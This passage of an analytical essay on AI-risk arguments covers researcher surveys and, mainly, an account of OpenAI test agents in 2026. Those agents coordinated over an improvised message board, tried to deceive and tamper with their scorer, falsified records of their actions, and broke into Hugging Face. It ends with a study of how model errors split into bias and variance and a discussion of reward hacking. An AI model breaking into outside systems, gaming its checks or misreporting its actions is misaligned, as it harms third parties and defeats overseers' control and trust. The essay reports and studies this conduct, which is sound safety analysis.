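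Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the odds. Let $p$ be the chance that language models are the route. If a pause delays that route by $d$ years and brings the alternative forward by $a$ years, it buys time on average when

$$p\,d>(1-p)\,a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{a}{a+d}.$$

If the pause delays language models by a year and speeds up the alternative by three months, the threshold is 20%. Someone who gives language models a 50% chance should then favour the pause and someone who gives them 10% should oppose it, even if both are equally frightened of AI. Opposing a pause is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks AI is safe.

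The sign of $a$ is in doubt. A reader objected that better language models speed up all research, including the search for new algorithms, so a pause would slow that search too. Byrnes replied that he classed language-model assistants with the programming tools researchers already used, and that he wasn't very confident about the overall balance. That classification was easier to defend for the assistants of 2023 than for Astra, which wrote its own pathfinding program to get through a maze. If models like Astra really help researchers, a pause delays both routes, which strengthens the case for it.

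Another reader pointed out that "language models are limited" could mean several things. It could mean that scaling up the current design will never produce the missing capabilities, that the same design would produce them with different training data or a different objective, or that only a different architecture would. These claims call for different policies, because a cap on model size might matter a lot if only a small change in training is needed, but very little if the whole design has to be replaced.

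Byrnes proposes slowing the spread of ideas. He asks researchers not to publish insights that would bring transformative AI closer, and their managers not to base hiring and promotion on open publications. He doesn't expect this to delay transformative AI by much. Constantin is more hopeful about persuasion, apparently because she thinks far fewer people need persuading.

### Whether researchers link the two views

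Byrnes chose his examples to illustrate a mistake, so they don't show how common it is. Some evidence on that comes from Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released (Gates, 2022). Gates picked 92 of them at random from people with papers at two large machine-learning conferences in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the main arguments for existential risk and asked the researchers what they thought.

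Three quarters of the surveyed researchers said at some point that general AI would come eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% were very unsure. Some gave more than one answer. Another 22% of the whole group said it would never come, most often because they couldn't see it emerging from current progress. The interpolation objection leads to roughly the same conclusion.

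The interviewees disagreed about whether the argument for an alignment problem was valid. Those who rejected it commonly said that researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of development, that testing would catch them, or that nobody would design the system's objective so badly. Others said that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. So when researchers had to answer the alignment argument directly, their common objections were about alignment, not about whether machines will be capable enough to be dangerous.

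Yet the researchers' views on the two subjects were related. Those who accepted the alignment argument were quite likely to expect general AI. Those who expected general AI were only somewhat more likely than others to accept the argument.

That asymmetry may be mere arithmetic. Here is an invented group of 100 researchers, in which 75 expect general AI and half accept the argument:

| | Accept the alignment argument | Reject it |
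|---|---|---|
| Expect general AI | 45 | 30 |
| Don't expect it | 5 | 20 |

Of the 50 people who accept the argument, 90% expect general AI, while 60% of the 75 who expect general AI accept the argument. The percentages differ because more people expect general AI than accept the argument, so we don't need a special pattern of reasoning to explain the difference.

The correlation needs explaining, because someone who kept the two questions apart could think that general AI will never exist and still find the argument valid as a claim about what would happen if it did. Some interviewees may have rejected the argument because they didn't believe general AI would exist, which is the confusion Byrnes complains about. Or familiarity with the subject may have made people more open to both ideas. In Gates's early results, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, compared with 76% for AI safety.

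Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some support to the second explanation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. Field found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. That is closer to a disagreement about alignment than about dates. Even so, 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

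In the same year, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 54% of them would hold both views (76 + 78 − 100 = 54). The surveys recruited different people, so the figure is only suggestive, but it would be surprising if doubt about scaling and concern about catastrophe rarely occurred together. Field's statement is also broad enough that someone who worries only about misuse could agree with it.

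AI Impacts, the group Grace worked for, asks a better question for this purpose. Its surveys have researchers assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task and then say how good or bad the result would be, which separates how dangerous the machines would be from when they will arrive. In the 2016 survey, as Gates reports, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of such machines within about 45 years, or by roughly 2061, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In the late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the 50% date was 2047, but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

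Forecasts therefore moved about 14 years closer while the median estimate of danger stayed at 5%. This is what one would expect if researchers treated the two questions separately, but it is weak evidence that they did. The samples differed, and 5% is a round number that people may choose when they mean "small but not zero". The median can also stay the same when individual estimates move in opposite directions.

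None of these figures pairs a researcher's timeline with the same researcher's concern about alignment. Gates's correlation comes closest, but it concerns whether general AI will arrive at all, not when. Finding out for how many researchers capability is the crux would require asking the same people about timelines and alignment before and after a result like Astra's, and seeing whose estimate of the danger changed.

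## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: how capable systems fail in unplanned situations

The CoinRun agent and the models with emergent misalignment acted only for the length of a game, an answer or a single assignment. A split objector, who doubts only that coherent goal pursuit carries over, could reasonably call those experiments too short to matter. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together on a project for about four days and broke into the AI company Hugging Face along the way. OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

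The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as METR's.

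### The test and the break-in

ExploitGym tests hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability.

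Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the specified way, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

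OpenAI says its agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems during the attack, gained administrator-level access to part of them, and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What the agents were after

The evidence about the agents' aims comes mainly from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer, the program that would grade them, to check a record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way. So hundreds of agents started looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there.

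OpenAI describes the agents more simply as looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's explanation fits better with the fact that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account the agents were trying to get a passing score, but METR's involves a longer plan, in which they broke into a company to learn about a scorer they intended to deceive later.

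The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI never set up the check they feared, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

LeCun said these agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. That is hard to reconcile with the instructions, which ruled out other methods, or with the chains of thought in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A partial defence of his claim is that agents on the board also received requests from one another and may have treated these as instructions. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

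Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it studied showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

### Four days towards one outcome

Much of the agents' activity on the board counts as coherent. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the newcomer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon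 joined it.

The agents also got in each other's way. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Several set up alerts to report when the scorer ran, then triggered the alerts themselves and had to apologize. When the period METR studied ended on 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them.

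The agents competently carried out many of the steps in their attempt to defeat a check that didn't exist, and those steps did the damage. This is hard to reconcile with the general version of the interpolation objection, though an interpolationist can fairly say that agents that spend days on such an attempt aren't very competent.

The split objector is in a better position, because four days is still much shorter than months. She can also point out that no single network had to retain the plan, since later agents could read it on the board. That is a good description of what happened, but it makes her view less reassuring. People with poor memories can run a company for decades if they write things down, and groups of agents may make up for their members' limits in the same way.

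The evidence for this coordination relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, which did most of the reading because the transcripts were so long. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and can't rule out that the model lied. The participation figures also rely on automated classification, though the investigators checked some by hand.

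The investigation did not cover several important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't find out why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that an external process shut the agents down, in which case the attack ended partly by luck.

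### Test conditions

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary tests afterwards, it found that the software and instructions from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is a good reason not to expect ordinary users' agents to behave the same way.

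It also suggests that a little tuning could have kept the agents within bounds, as Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization requires. No prompt could have made the impossible tasks solvable. But OpenAI also wanted the agents to leave other companies' computers alone, and they seem to have needed only a modest change to become far more reliable at that.

We can't tell from one incident how common such behaviour is. The agents on the board were a small fraction of those OpenAI launched, and investigators studied them because something had gone wrong. But METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised ways to communicate, so the message board, at least, wasn't unique.

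### Whether training had covered it

The interpolationist's better reply is that much of this was familiar to the agents. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the models involved had earned rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs.

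During training, agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and the more serious cases increased sharply. The research model had trained while an earlier message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

So training had rewarded hacking, score-seeking and sending messages. A coverage objector has no particular reason to be surprised by the incident. She might even say that it confirms her view, since the agents did what they had practised.

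OpenAI's account only partly supports this reply. OpenAI says the message board took the models out of the "typical distribution" of their training, in which agents collaborate through an official tool. A joint attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company was presumably also new to them. The agents had to combine familiar skills in a new way, and did so well enough to break in.

If the coverage objector insists that the agents were only interpolating, she has to accept that interpolation can now produce dangerous behaviour. Her reassurance depended on takeovers being unlike anything in the training data. But OpenAI didn't deliberately teach its agents to break out of their test environments. They learned to get around restrictions partly because some training tasks were faulty or relied on tools that didn't work, and OpenAI discovered how common this had become only when it searched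 for it afterwards. A limit on a network's abilities is much less useful for safety if its developers don't know where it is.

She also expected a hostile system to struggle against opponents who were looking for its weaknesses. The incident is a poor test of this because, for most of the attack, the agents faced security systems but not a coordinated effort to stop them. Many of the most active agents had already stopped when Hugging Face shut out the remaining ones on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its side until 19 July.

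### Consistent errors and random errors

A more systematic way to study how capable models fail is to give them the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether models tend to make the same mistake repeatedly or different mistakes each time. They divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

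Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose three models each make four attempts at a question whose right answer is 10.

| Invented model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 12, 14 | 13 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| B | 8, 14, 14, 8 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
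| C | 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 75% |

Models A and B are about equally inaccurate, but A reliably gives answers near 13, as if 13 were its target, while B's answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, where a model assigns probabilities to the options, they use an equivalent division based on the distance between probability distributions.

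If highly capable models usually fail like B, then models can become more capable without coherently pursuing a wrong goal. The split objector expects this, and her view would then be a claim about alignment with some evidence behind it. If models fail more like A as they improve, they become better at reaching the wrong outcome, so the risk from misalignment increases with capability.

### What the measurements found

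Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, whose shared design let them compare sizes up to 32 billion parameters. These models were current in the summer of 2025, well before Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model wants to survive. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 attempts per question.

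Their clearest finding is that errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the *same* question, split into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed the same or rose as models got larger, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy.

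They also trained networks of different sizes on the toy problem of imitating a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This is the most helpful result in the study for the split objector, because it separates knowing a goal from being able to stick to it.

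Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Like Marcus's concern about unreliable systems, this would still be a reason to worry, but about different disasters.

### Objections to the study

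The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the word "incoherent", because the measure is a ratio and doesn't depend on how much error there is. Model C in the table scores 75% although it is right three times out of four and only slightly wrong the other time. Few people would call that model incoherent in the ordinary sense. A very powerful system could also score high if its few mistakes were random.

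One of the researchers replied under the post that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The study measures whether separate attempts go wrong in the same way. It doesn't measure how often a model makes mistakes, or whether the mistakes within a single long attempt are all in the same direction. The split objector cares a great deal about that last kind of consistency, because it bears on whether a system sticks to a purpose over time.

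The ratio is still informative. If a model's bias is close to zero, its behaviour is about right on average, and it is better for the remaining errors to point in different directions. But this applies only to the tasks in the test. A model hiding a harmful aim would have good reason to answer test questions correctly, so its bias would look small. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clear right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

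The post makes another good point about the toy problem. The smaller networks missed the lowest point because they weren't skilled enough to follow the path, and there is no sign that they had a different goal. The larger networks' lower bias therefore mostly reflects greater skill, and it is a stretch to treat it as evidence about whether a capable system would acquire the wrong goal.

The multiple-choice format could also explain the result about reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make almost any of them seem plausible. The spread of answers would then reflect the question as much as the model. This seems less likely to explain the similar result for software repairs, which have no fixed list of options.

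Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their prediction. They argue that systems that consistently optimize for a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems that change over time, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. The post replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces them anyway. Rarity implies only that models that can finish long and difficult tasks take effort to build, and AI companies are working hard to build them.

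### Shared discoveries and faulty rewards

Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made errors more random, while OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. Both findings can be true because the agents tried many different methods, most of which failed, but were all trying to get a passing score.

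They could also learn from each other, unlike the models in the study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.5% chance of stumbling on a way to get past some obstacle. A single agent will almost certainly fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.995^{1000}\approx 99.3\%.$$

If the successful agent tells the others, all of them can get past the obstacle. Something similar happened at Hugging Face, where one agent posted a breakthrough and hundreds of others changed what they were doing to build on it. This much variation among isolated agents would mostly produce failures, but agents that share results can use it to search for solutions.

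Hägele and colleagues studied a simpler kind of sharing. When they averaged answers from $E$ separate attempts, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, while the bias stayed the same. They consider this impractical for real-world actions, because people usually can't reset the world and try again. That is true of many actions, but the agents on the message board could often let one agent take the risk, and the others could then use what it learned.

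The other important difference is in what training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between the objective and what people wanted. If there is a mismatch, training can make a model more accurate by its own standard without bringing it closer to the intended answer.

Model B in the table, for example, has an average answer of 11 instead of 10, so its squared bias is 1. Suppose its developers caused this by accidentally rewarding answers near 11. Better training won't remove that bias, but it might reduce the variance tenfold, from 9 to 0.9, and then tenfold again to 0.09. The share of the error that comes from variance would fall from 90% to 47% and then to 8%. The model would become much more accurate overall, and almost all of its remaining error would be consistent.

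Hägele and colleagues share this worry and say their results make it relatively more important to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Their evidence supports the split objector best when developers reward what they want. In the training that led up to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI sometimes rewarded cheating instead.
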